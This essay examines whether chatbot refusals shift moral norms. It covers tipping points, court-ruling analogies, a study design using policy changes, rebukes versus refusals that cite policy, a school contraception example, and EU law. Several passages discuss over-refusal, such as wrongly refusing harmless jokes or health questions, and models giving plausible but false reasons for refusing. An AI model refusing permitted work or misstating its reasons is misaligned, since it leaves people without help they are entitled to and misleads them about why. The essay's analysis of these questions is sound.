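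An average also doesn't show how many people changed or by how much. In a town of 10,000 people, an average shift of 0.001 points could mean that 500 people each became 0.02 points stricter, which nobody would notice, or that ten people each became a full point stricter. If those ten write most of the reviews on the town's restaurant page, they might change what is normal there.

Refusals can change a perceived norm without persuading anyone that the behavior is wrong. If chatbots refuse to write insulting poems about classmates, and some students can't be bothered to write their own, fewer poems circulate. Other students may then conclude that people their age don't do this.

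### One adviser for everybody

The main argument for a large effect is that a popular chatbot gives very many people similar answers. If 10,000 people each ask a different friend how bad fake reviews are, and each friend's answer is off by about one point in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the average answer is off by only about 0.01 points (1 divided by the square root of 10,000). If all 10,000 ask the same chatbot and its answer is off by one point, the average answer is also off by one point. Even people who heavily discount the chatbot's opinion may still move in the same direction.

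Developers often build products on another company's model, which widens that model's reach. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that when such a model refuses to engage in political criticism, it may suppress expression in every product that uses it, and that users may not realize this.

Influence can also go around in a circle. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a chatbot that learns from its users while they learn from it. Each side treats the other's opinion as independent evidence, although it is partly an echo of its own. With $N-1$ users, $\lambda_1$ for the weight the chatbot gives each user's opinion and $\lambda_2$ for the weight each user gives the chatbot's, the group settles on a false belief if

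$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 users, this happens once both weights are above 0.1. Refusals could create such a loop if they made people stricter and the developer then trained the next version of the chatbot on those people's ratings. But the users in the model never talk to each other or notice the feedback, and their belief is an estimate of a quantity rather than a moral view. Developers also write some of a chatbot's rules themselves, which weakens the loop.

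### Could a small push tip a norm?

If a norm rests on what people expect of each other, a small push might overturn it. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, group members paired off at random, and both partners typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Soon everyone in a group was using the same name.

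The researchers then added accomplices who always used a different name. In the five groups where accomplices made up less than 25% of members, an average of only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra accomplice determined whether the others switched.

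The jump happens because people choose the name that would have earned them the most in their recent rounds. Switching to the new name loses money until enough partners use it. After that, switching earns more than keeping the old name, and each person who switches increases the gain for the rest.

If moral norms tip in the same way, the formula could badly understate the effect of refusals on a norm that is already close to tipping. But chatbots would have to produce people much like the accomplices, who never wavered and met the other members one after another. Someone who rates fake reviews 0.2 points lower after a refusal is far less committed. Centola and colleagues also stress that 25% is not a universal threshold. Their participants had no moral attachment to any name and were paid to agree on one. The threshold rose only slightly in simulations where people favored the old convention,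 but the researchers did not test this with real people.

Tipping is most plausible in small groups. A chatbot is unlikely to turn a quarter of a country against fake reviews, but it might turn two people against them in a marketing team of eight who all use the same chatbot. Those two would be a quarter of the team, which would be enough to tip it.

### Why the effect may stay small

Refusals are rare in ordinary use, and many go to people who already know the rule. Someone who asks for help breaking into a bank account doesn't learn from the refusal that theft is wrong.

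Models also differ in what they refuse, so a user who is refused by one can try another. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, point out that refusals can affect which models people choose and whether they make risky requests. If one chatbot refuses to write a fake review and a second one writes it, the user may conclude that the first was just too strict.

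Others ask again. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied logs of conversations with 15 models. In one set of GPT-3.5-turbo logs, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty, which made the chatbot produce another answer. Of the rest, 78% repeated or escalated the request. These users were unusually persistent, and many seem to have treated the refusal as an obstacle rather than an opinion.

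Longer moral conversations can also fail to change behavior. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers randomly assigned Reddit users who had posted toxic comments to a conversation with a chatbot or to a control group. Over the next month, the groups did not differ significantly in how active or toxic they were, how often moderators acted on their comments, or, where the researchers checked, how often they were suspended. Since these conversations had no measurable effect on behavior, a one-line refusal seems unlikely to have one.

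### What a court ruling changed

The US Supreme Court is a useful comparison because it also sends one message to a very large number of people, most of whom never read its reasons. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* found that people's perceptions of social norms changed after the Court's 2015 ruling for same-sex marriage, but their personal attitudes did not. The change was still there weeks later and appeared regardless of political ideology, according to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017).

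Margaret Tankard, who led the study, explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* that personal opinions are hard to change because they are tied to other views, such as religious ones. Beliefs about what others think are easier to change because they have fewer such ties. If refusals work like court rulings, perceived norms should change first, and a survey of only people's own views could miss the effect.

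People can learn about a norm from what others say and do, from summaries such as opinion polls, or from an institution's decisions. *The Impact of Laws on Norms Perceptions* gives a second example of an institution's influence. Telling people about a new law allowing adoption of a same-sex partner's child made them think society disapproved less of same-sex parents. People had been overestimating this disapproval, so learning about the law made their beliefs more accurate.

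A chatbot's refusal is a weaker signal than a law or court ruling, partly because judges and legislators can claim to speak for a public and an AI company can't. People who hear about a major ruling can also assume that many others have heard about it, but a refused user doesn't know how many others got the same reply. News coverage of a popular chatbot's new refusal policy would be a closer parallel to a ruling.

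The public's reaction to a policy might matter more than the policy itself. *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* found that people's estimates of public support for legal abortion rose by 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points after the 2022 ruling, even though the ruling restricted abortion rights. If people ridiculed a company for refusing harmless jokes, its policy could likewise make such jokes seem more widely accepted. In the same study, beliefs about how many Americans morally oppose abortion didn't change significantly, so people can revise what they think others want to allow without revising what they think others consider right.

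Attitudes may also change over longer periods than the five months of the 2015 survey. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* describes a study in which anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had legalized same-sex marriage themselves. In the 15 states where the federal ruling imposed it, bias had been falling but rose after the ruling. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, told Inverse that they couldn't determine the cause of this backlash from the data, but that people may have felt the ruling threatened their values. The two groups of states also differed in other ways. Still, people may resist a norm that seems to come from outside, and for most users a model's refusal comes from a distant company.

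### ChatGPT's words in human speech

The best evidence that chatbots can influence a whole population concerns vocabulary. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for words that ChatGPT favors, such as "delve", in unscripted podcast conversations. The latest version of the study covers 824,634 episodes, published up to April 2026. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers used a synthetic control, which combines other words whose use had followed a similar pattern before ChatGPT was released.

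In science and technology podcasts, speakers used "delve" about 44% more than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Its use later dropped to 15% below the expected level, after the word had become known as a sign of AI writing and newer models had begun to use it less. Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common.

An experiment with 496 people suggests how this happens. They played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

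None of this shows a change in moral views. People who start saying "mug" instead of "cup" haven't been persuaded of anything, and they give up nothing by switching. Adopting a moral judgment may mean giving up something they want or admitting that they were wrong. The words ChatGPT uses often can also appear in any reply, whereas users seldom see moral objections. The decline of "delve" suggests that influence could also reverse. If people came to recognize a certain kind of moral remark as typical of chatbots, they might avoid it so as not to sound like one.

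### Are people's views becoming more alike?

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that language models tend to continue a text in the most typical way, and that people then absorb these typical expressions and ideas. Qiu and colleagues looked for such an effect in 837,989 conversations between users and ChatGPT models over a year. They took the concepts in users' messages that had most to do with morality, politics or religion, and measured how closely related those concepts were to each other.

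The trend in the diversity of these concepts turned downward after each of three model updates. Over the whole year, however, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active individuals, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence "early-stage" and aren't certain what caused the drops.

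The study measured which subjects people raised, and those subjects can change while people's moral views stay the same. If users stop asking about a wide range of religions and all ask about abortion, their messages become less diverse even if they disagree about abortion as much as before.

Measures of diversity can also mislead when they depend on text length. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) withdraws an earlier finding that language models had narrowed conservative speech on Reddit more than progressive speech. The original measure varied with comment length, and a measure that didn't showed no such narrowing across six million comments.

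### Using a policy change as an experiment

To find out whether refusals change norms, researchers could take advantage of a change in one chatbot's policy. Suppose that chatbot A starts refusing to write fake reviews and chatbot B continues to write them. Researchers survey both chatbots' users before and after the change. A's users may become stricter for unrelated reasons, such as a scandal about fake reviews, but the scandal should affect B's users too. Subtracting the change among B's users from the change among A's removes it:

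$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

If the average permissibility rating falls from 3.5 to 3.2 among A's users and from 3.6 to 3.5 among B's, the estimated effect is −0.3 − (−0.1) = −0.2 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups' views would have changed by the same amount without the new policy, even if they started out different. Researchers can't test this "parallel trends" assumption directly, but several surveys before the change would show whether the groups' views had been moving together.

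The policy change might also drive some users from A to B. If those who leave see nothing wrong with fake reviews, the average acceptability rating falls among A's users and rises among B's, even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this by following the same people and counting them in their original group even if they switch. This makes the estimate more conservative, because some people in A's group will no longer encounter A's refusals.

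Influence can also spread between the groups. If A's users tell B's users that fake reviews are wrong, both groups become stricter and the subtraction hides part of the effect. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026), which applies the method to website traffic from ChatGPT, lists this problem and two others that would affect a study of refusals: an uncertain starting date and several changes at once. AI companies often change what their models refuse without announcing it, and a new model may also be friendlier, more accurate or more persuasive, any of which could change users' views.

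The hardest problem may be that the effect is so small. Suppose changes in individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.001 points with an ordinary significance test, a study would need about 35 million people in each group. Surveying only people who had asked for fake reviews before the change would require far fewer. If they all heard refusals, about 900 per group would be enough to detect an immediate shift of 0.2 points, and about 88,000 per group to detect the 0.02 points that remain after a year in the starting case. But this survey would miss any effect on their friends.

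### Has anyone tried it?

No one seems to have published a study that uses a change in refusal policy to measure a change in moral judgments or perceived norms. Some studies have used the same method on related questions. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026) compares languages that did and didn't get a redesigned warning, which Google shows to people who search for such material. It measures behavior, such as clicks on links to help and visits to helplines. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares countries with and without access to an AI writing tool. The tool changed the text of petitions but not their outcomes, which is another reason not to assume that a change in people's language means anything else has changed.

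Kireyev provides the closest evidence on refusals themselves. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse one user's request and grant a nearly identical one from another. Comparing such users shows the refusal's effect. In 7 of the 13 comparisons with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

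In the same study, users refused by one model were 21 points less likely to continue than others, but the gap shrank to 3 points after accounting for what they had asked. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply. They may well differ in their moral views too, so we could learn little about the effect of refusals from a survey that only compared refused users with everyone else.

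A company could add a survey to this design, asking both groups a week later how acceptable the act is and how many people they think would disapprove. It could also assign replies deliberately. Kireyev notes that testing a refusal policy this way is ethically difficult because the company must knowingly grant some risky requests it would otherwise refuse. But the company could refuse everyone and give only half of them a moral reason, which would isolate the effect of the moral objection without producing any extra fake reviews.

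Comparing individual users would still miss any influence they have on other people. To measure that, a company could add the moral wording to its chatbot's refusals in some countries months before others and survey the general public in all of them, including people who never use a chatbot. Even then, a national survey could detect only a fairly large effect.

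## Who is responsible for the moral influence of refusals

Companies have to decide how their chatbots refuse long before anyone can measure how the refusals affect a society's norms. A company that wanted no moral influence might build a chatbot that does whatever people ask and never comments. The usual objection is that silence isn't neutral, because complying also conveys something.

### Is a silent machine neutral?

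The argument needs three premises. A machine that receives a request has to respond in some way, even if only by ignoring it. People infer from the response what the machine or its maker finds acceptable. This inference affects what they find acceptable themselves. If all three premises are true, every response has some moral influence.

The evidence that people read approval into compliance is fairly good. Elder points out in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships* that people in the robot experiments took a reply that ignored the morality of an order as approval of the order, and then found the act more acceptable. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, applies the same reasoning when it describes refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as "a form of agenda" that endorses the status quo.

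A chatbot's compliance is evidence of its maker's moral views only if the chatbot might have refused. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of the requests its maker considers wrong and 1% of the others, and a user thinks there is a 50% chance the maker disapproves of fake reviews. The user should raise that estimate to about 99% if the chatbot refuses to write one, and lower it to about 9% if it complies. If the chatbot never refused anything, its compliance would leave the estimate at 50%.

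This is awkward for strict companies, because the more reliably a chatbot refuses what its maker considers wrong, the more reason users have to infer that the requests it grants are acceptable. It also means the argument applies best where people expect an objection, as they might from the ethically trained robot in the first survey.

A machine that sometimes refuses can't avoid having some influence, but that doesn't make every influence equally legitimate. A doctor answering a patient's question about abortion can't avoid conveying something by tone of voice, but this doesn't justify lecturing the patient. Influence is easier to defend if people can see it, argue with it and go elsewhere, and if whoever exerts it has some standing to do so.

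### The case for objecting

Tom Williams, Qin Zhu, Gordon Briggs and their coauthors argue that a machine should object to a wrongful request and say why. Since robots will influence people anyway, these researchers want robots to support good norms instead of accidentally weakening them. Briggs and colleagues add that the person giving the order isn't the only one whose wishes count. If someone tells a robot to walk off a cliff, an objection alerts that person if the order was a mistake, and a refusal protects the robot's owner if it was deliberate. They also suspect that people would take too mild an objection to a serious wrong as tacit approval.

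Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, go further and defend rebukes that blame the person. They interpret Confucian ethics as an ethics of roles, where what people owe each other depends on whether they are parent and child, ruler and minister, or friends. On this view, a good friend tells you when you are about to do wrong, and a friend who only pleases you has failed you. Confucius distrusted people with "a clever tongue and fine appearance."

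On this account, a rebuke makes people feel ashamed, and shame makes them reflect on what kind of person they are becoming. The ancient philosopher Mencius considered the capacity for shame an innate tendency that can grow into righteousness. With practice, people learn to blame themselves and no longer need the robot to do it. The 17th-century philosopher Wang Fuzhi thought a slightly selfish desire recedes if blame follows at once. A refusal is well timed in this sense because it responds to a plan before anyone has carried it out.

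The Confucian case has conditions that chatbots rarely meet. A friend should blame you only if this is likely to make you reflect, which requires knowing you fairly well. *Confucian Robot Ethics* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2019) says that whether a robot may blame someone depends on its role, their relationship and how well it knows the person's character. It notes that a father who ignores his daughter's rude request may affect her differently from a stranger who does the same. A chatbot is a stranger to someone asking it their first question, though a robot that has cared for a person for years might resemble a friend.

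Rebukes may also work best on people who need them least. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Kronrod and colleagues, which found that blunt assertions were more persuasive to people who already considered an issue important, while polite language worked better on people who didn't. Someone who casually asks for a fake review is probably in the second group.

Elder warns that shame can prevent learning. Students often take a teacher's criticism of a draft as a personal attack and revise as little as they can, but they revise much more after automated feedback. Language learners paired with a robot tutor made more mistakes early on and improved more in the long run, perhaps because they weren't afraid of embarrassing themselves. If people learn from machines because they don't feel judged, a machine that judges them loses that advantage. These examples concern writing and languages, and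 moral learning may be different. Elder still sees a use for robot rebukes, because a cartoonish robot might let people examine their own shame without the resentment that a human critic provokes.

Elder also says Zhu and colleagues found that rebukes make people like robots more. The experiment behind this claim doesn't support it, since Briggs and colleagues report that Pepper's average likeability fell after every combination of request and reply.

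The machine's stated reason may also not be the real one. Briggs and colleagues want robots to have explicit moral principles that they can cite, and point out that a system that learns only from examples can't justify a decision by a principle it never represented. Developers now train chatbots on written principles as well as examples, which should reduce this problem.

### Declining without moralizing

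OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to refuse some requests without preaching. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it is okay to enjoy reading hardcore erotica with a spouse, and the model should answer that it is. When the user then asks why the model won't write any, it should reply that OpenAI's policies currently prohibit explicit content and offer other help, such as with character development. If the model instead defends the prohibition, OpenAI labels the reply a violation. Ideally, the user learns the company's rule from the refusal and nothing about right and wrong.

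OpenAI says it wants its models "to assist humanity, not to shape it." Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and character the company wants its model to have, similarly treats lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance as a fault. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, partly because a model that nudged everyone toward its own views could affect society far more than one person could. Claude may decline without giving its reasons, but it should make clear that it is declining.

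Scale is the best argument for chatbots refusing without passing moral judgment. A friend's rebuke is one of many opinions a person hears, whereas a chatbot might give the same rebuke to millions of people who never chose it as a friend. Withholding judgment also limits the damage from over-refusal. If a chatbot wrongly refuses a harmless joke and cites a policy, it annoys the user, but if it calls the joke immoral, it also insults someone who did nothing wrong.

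A refusal that cites only a rule, such as "Our policy prohibits this," protects users from persuasion but gives them no reason to examine. A user told that a fake review would deceive diners can dispute that claim, and may come to agree with it. Respecting someone's reasoning arguably means giving them reasons. Citing policy can also hide a commercial motive. One of the three goals OpenAI lists for its models' behavior is protecting the company from legal and reputational harm.

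Respect for individual autonomy is itself a moral position. A commentary in Lawfare calls Anthropic's constitution "aggressively" Western and individualist because it treats the autonomous, rational individual as the basic unit of moral concern. A Confucian could object that a companion who stays silent when people do wrong isn't respecting them.

These documents also describe what the companies intend, and OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow its rules. In tests by Li and colleagues, models still gave an ethical reason for most of their refusals.

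### Leaving disputed questions open

Krügel and colleagues recommend that chatbots withhold moral verdicts or, preferably, give the arguments on both sides. OpenAI has adopted a version of this. Its models are supposed to describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance when asked whether euthanasia should be legal, but to say clearly that slavery is wrong when asked whether it should be legal.

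Someone then has to decide which questions are open. One of OpenAI's examples is "Is it ok to celebrate Independence Day?", to which the model should reply "Absolutely!" OpenAI objects to a reply that urges the user to reflect on the nation's history, because that would imply there is a correct way to celebrate. The objection is sensible if the user only wants reassurance, but some Americans consider the holiday morally complicated, and for them "Absolutely!" is one side of a disagreement.

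Presenting several views involves similar choices. OpenAI tells its models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Acceptance varies by place, so a model that follows this rule will tend to repeat the local majority's opinion or, if it averages over everyone, give that opinion very little space.

This approach also works better for questions than for requests. A chatbot can describe both sides of the debate about euthanasia and stop there. If someone asks for a fake review, the chatbot can describe the debate about honesty in advertising, but it still has to write the review or refuse.

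### Asking the public

If some moral influence is unavoidable, perhaps the people it affects should write the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project tried this with Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers built a constitution from statements that both groups tended to support. It overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own constitution.

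The researchers trained one model on each constitution. On contentious topics, the model trained on the public's version tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing. It also showed less social bias on a standard test and did equally well in language and mathematics. This suggests that public input can change how a model refuses without making it less capable.

However, the method leaves out the disputes that most need settling. One statement was that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another was nearly the reverse. Neither got enough support from both groups to be included. A public constitution built from consensus therefore gives much less guidance on refusals about abortion, where people disagree, than on fraud and violence, where they already agree.

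The members of the public who took part were all Americans, although people in many countries use Claude. Anthropic also still decides what to do with the results. It later used one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, in its Claude 3 models. Mona Sloane and colleagues had warned in 2020 that consulting people without giving them power can amount to "participation-washing."

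OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute several September 2025 revisions of the Model Spec to Collective Alignment, the company's process for consulting the public. The revisions affected the parts about what models should refuse and how they should handle disputed subjects.

Another option is to let the rules vary by culture. Briggs and colleagues observe that cultures have different norms and weigh them differently, so whether a robot should refuse on moral grounds depends on where it is. But people within a culture disagree, and its rules may come from whoever holds power there. DeepSeek's refusals of pages on sensitive Chinese topics also follow local rules. OpenAI says that localizing ChatGPT should never override more important principles, but it makes an exception for complying with the law, which a repressive government controls.

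Someone could combine these approaches by asking the public what chatbots should refuse, having the chatbot name the harm when it refuses, and leaving disputed questions open. The sharpest conflict is over blame, and the evidence supports the companies' position, since Pepper's rebuke had no clear advantage over its milder objection. But it doesn't support withholding reasons, because giving them makes a refusal seem more appropriate. Briggs and colleagues mention that a robot can object without blaming anyone by commenting on its own conduct, as in "I would be a bad robot if I did that!"

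### A school chatbot and a question about contraception

Suppose a 15-year-old asks her school's homework chatbot which kinds of contraception work best, and it replies, "I can't talk about that. It isn't appropriate." She may conclude that using contraception is shameful, or only that asking about it is. An education company built the chatbot on a large developer's model, and the school chose the settings. Who is responsible for her conclusion depends on where the refusal came from.

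| Cause of the refusal | Who is mainly responsible | What the chatbot should have said |
|---|---|---|
| The model mistook a health question for a sexual one | The developer | An answer to the question |
| The education company blocked the subject to avoid complaints | The education company | "This product doesn't cover contraception." |
| The school allows only coursework | The school | "Your school has limited me to coursework. The school nurse can help you." |
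| A law restricts what schools may teach about sex | The government | "The law here limits what I can tell students about this." |

The school and the developer can both be at fault, and blaming the school doesn't reduce the developer's responsibility to the student. A school may have good reasons to limit a homework chatbot to homework. The moral damage comes from the words "it isn't appropriate", which present an administrative rule as a moral judgment. If the school's instructions didn't contain those words, the developer is responsible for training a model that added them.

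The developer's published rules may show whether it intended the refusal. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* commits the company to putting teenagers' safety first and pointing them to trusted people offline, without talking down to them. Its release notes list what ChatGPT should refuse to do with users aged 13 to 17, including violent or sexualized role-play, dangerous activities and helping to hide harm. A factual question about contraception isn't on the list. If these rules applied to the model and neither the school nor the education company had added others, the refusal was probably a mistake.

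OpenAI also gives examples of how a model can mention a restriction without moralizing. In one, a business has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and give the distance in kilometers, because switching units without saying so would mislead the user. A school's chatbot could mention the limit on discussing contraception just as briefly.

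However, OpenAI lets businesses mark their instructions as confidential, and its models should then neither confirm nor deny what the instructions contain. If the school or the education company does this, the student may not be able to find out that a rule exists, let alone who made it. Whoever chooses to hide the rule takes on more of the responsibility for how she interprets the refusal.

OpenAI lets businesses set their own rules for its models partly because it expects those with overly restrictive rules to lose customers. This argument is weak for schools because the customer is the school, not the student, and the school may prefer a restrictive chatbot that never causes trouble with parents. OpenAI notes that users can always turn to its own products, where it promises more openness about the rules, but a student can't do that on a school computer that blocks other chatbots.

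If the law requires the refusal, the government is responsible for the restriction, and the school and companies are responsible for saying that the law requires it. The school and companies might still share the blame for a rule that goes further than the law, such as one that blocks answers to students' questions when the law restricts only lessons.

The student bears very little responsibility. She asked a reasonable question, didn't choose the chatbot and can't inspect its rules. By contrast, if an adult asks for a fake review, is told that it would deceive diners, and goes to another chatbot to get one, the adult is responsible for ignoring the objection, however it was worded.

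### Does EU law cover refusals?

The European Union's AI Act is the most obvious law to consult, because it bans some kinds of manipulation by AI. The ban has applied since February 2025 and has several conditions, all of which must hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
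- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An open refusal to write a fake review, such as "I won't write this, because it would deceive diners", is neither subliminal nor deceptive. It gives the user a reason that helps them decide, and going without a fake review is hardly a significant harm.

The contraception case comes closer, because an unwanted pregnancy could count as significant harm and the student did need the information. But an open refusal isn't a deceptive technique. The analysis would change if someone had set up the chatbot to claim falsely that contraception doesn't work. A vague answer that seemed complete but deliberately left out emergency contraception would be a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether the omission was purposefully deceptive and whether it changed what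 she did.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behavior and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Refusing to answer a teenager doesn't by itself exploit her age.

Both bans concern behavior. If millions of refusals made people slightly stricter about fake reviews without changing what anyone did, neither ban would apply, even if the total shift in opinion were large.

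The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is broader in this respect. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to assess several severe risks, including "harmful manipulation", which covers the strategic distortion of people's beliefs as well as their behavior. The definition includes the use of persuasion or deception to target large populations.

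A company that secretly trained its chatbot to refuse in ways that would turn voters against a party could fall under this. An ordinary moral refusal doesn't seem to, because the company isn't using it as part of a strategy to distort anyone's beliefs. The code requires developers to assess a risk and reduce it if necessary, but it doesn't give a refused user a right to an explanation.

Social media users do have such a right in the EU. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a user's post must generally tell the user whether it acted under the law or its own terms, and offer a way to complain. But these rules protect content that users have posted, so they don't clearly apply when a chatbot declines to write something.

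### What companies owe their users

Since the law demands so little, the strongest duties are moral ones, and each has a cost.

A chatbot that refuses should state what kind of rule it is following. A student asking about contraception needs to know whether the chatbot treats it as wrong, the law restricts the subject, or the school has limited the chatbot to coursework. Businesses may find this embarrassing, since few want a chatbot to announce that it is refusing in order to avoid bad publicity. It is also technically difficult, because a model may be unable to identify the rule it is following and may give a plausible but false one. In that case, "I'm not able to help with this here, and I can't tell you why" is better than a false moral reason. A more specific answer can also help people get around the rule.

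A chatbot should make clear that it has refused, so that people can look for help elsewhere. This carries little risk for a question about contraception, where the chatbot can point to a nurse or doctor. It is riskier for dangerous requests, because telling people exactly what is missing from a chemistry answer tells them what to search for. A chatbot that should admit a refusal therefore doesn't always have to describe what it withheld.

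Companies should publish their refusal rules, with the date and reason for each change. Anthropic argues in *Claude's new constitution* that publication lets people tell which behavior it intended and which it didn't. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced that the new version was meant to cover every reason its models should refuse. By October, OpenAI said that the public version might not include every detail but was fully consistent with what it intended. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed rule about what weapons information to withhold can reveal that information.

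Publishing the rules is also less useful if a company can stop at any time. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* quotes a comment that, without a commitment to keep the full rules public, a company could adopt secret ones a year later without breaking a promise. Such a commitment would make it harder for the company to react quickly, but it would help researchers, who can't use a policy change to study norms if they don't know when it happened.

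Businesses that deploy chatbots should publish their restrictions too. OpenAI encourages them to be as open as it promises to be with ChatGPT users, but doesn't require it. A school could post a short list on its website of the subjects its chatbot won't discuss, with the reason for each. Some parents would object that the list is too long or too short, and schools may well prefer to avoid that argument, but parents can't challenge a rule they don't know about.

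Developers of widely used models should measure whether refusals change what users believe, because only they can compare large numbers of users who got different replies. But a company that learns which refusals change people's minds could use that knowledge to influence people for its own purposes. Outside researchers should therefore see the results, and the company should ask users for consent, even though people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't.

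Finally, people should be able to appeal. The workload would depend on how many do. If ChatGPT's users received nearly 16 million refusals or strong objections a week, as in the rough estimate based on Claude's rate, and appealed against 1% of them, reviewers would face about 160,000 appeals a week. At five minutes each, these would take more than 13,000 hours, the full-time work of over 330 people. The reviewers would also have to read private conversations, some of them about sex, illness or crime.

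A company could reduce the work of reviewing appeals by having a second model check them and pass only disputed or serious ones to people. But if the second model has similar training, it may repeat the first one's mistake. A school could handle appeals more easily. A button that sends the refused question to a school nurse, without the student's name, would get the student an answer and show the school which of its rules are causing trouble. Students might not press it, though, if they doubt that the message is anonymous.
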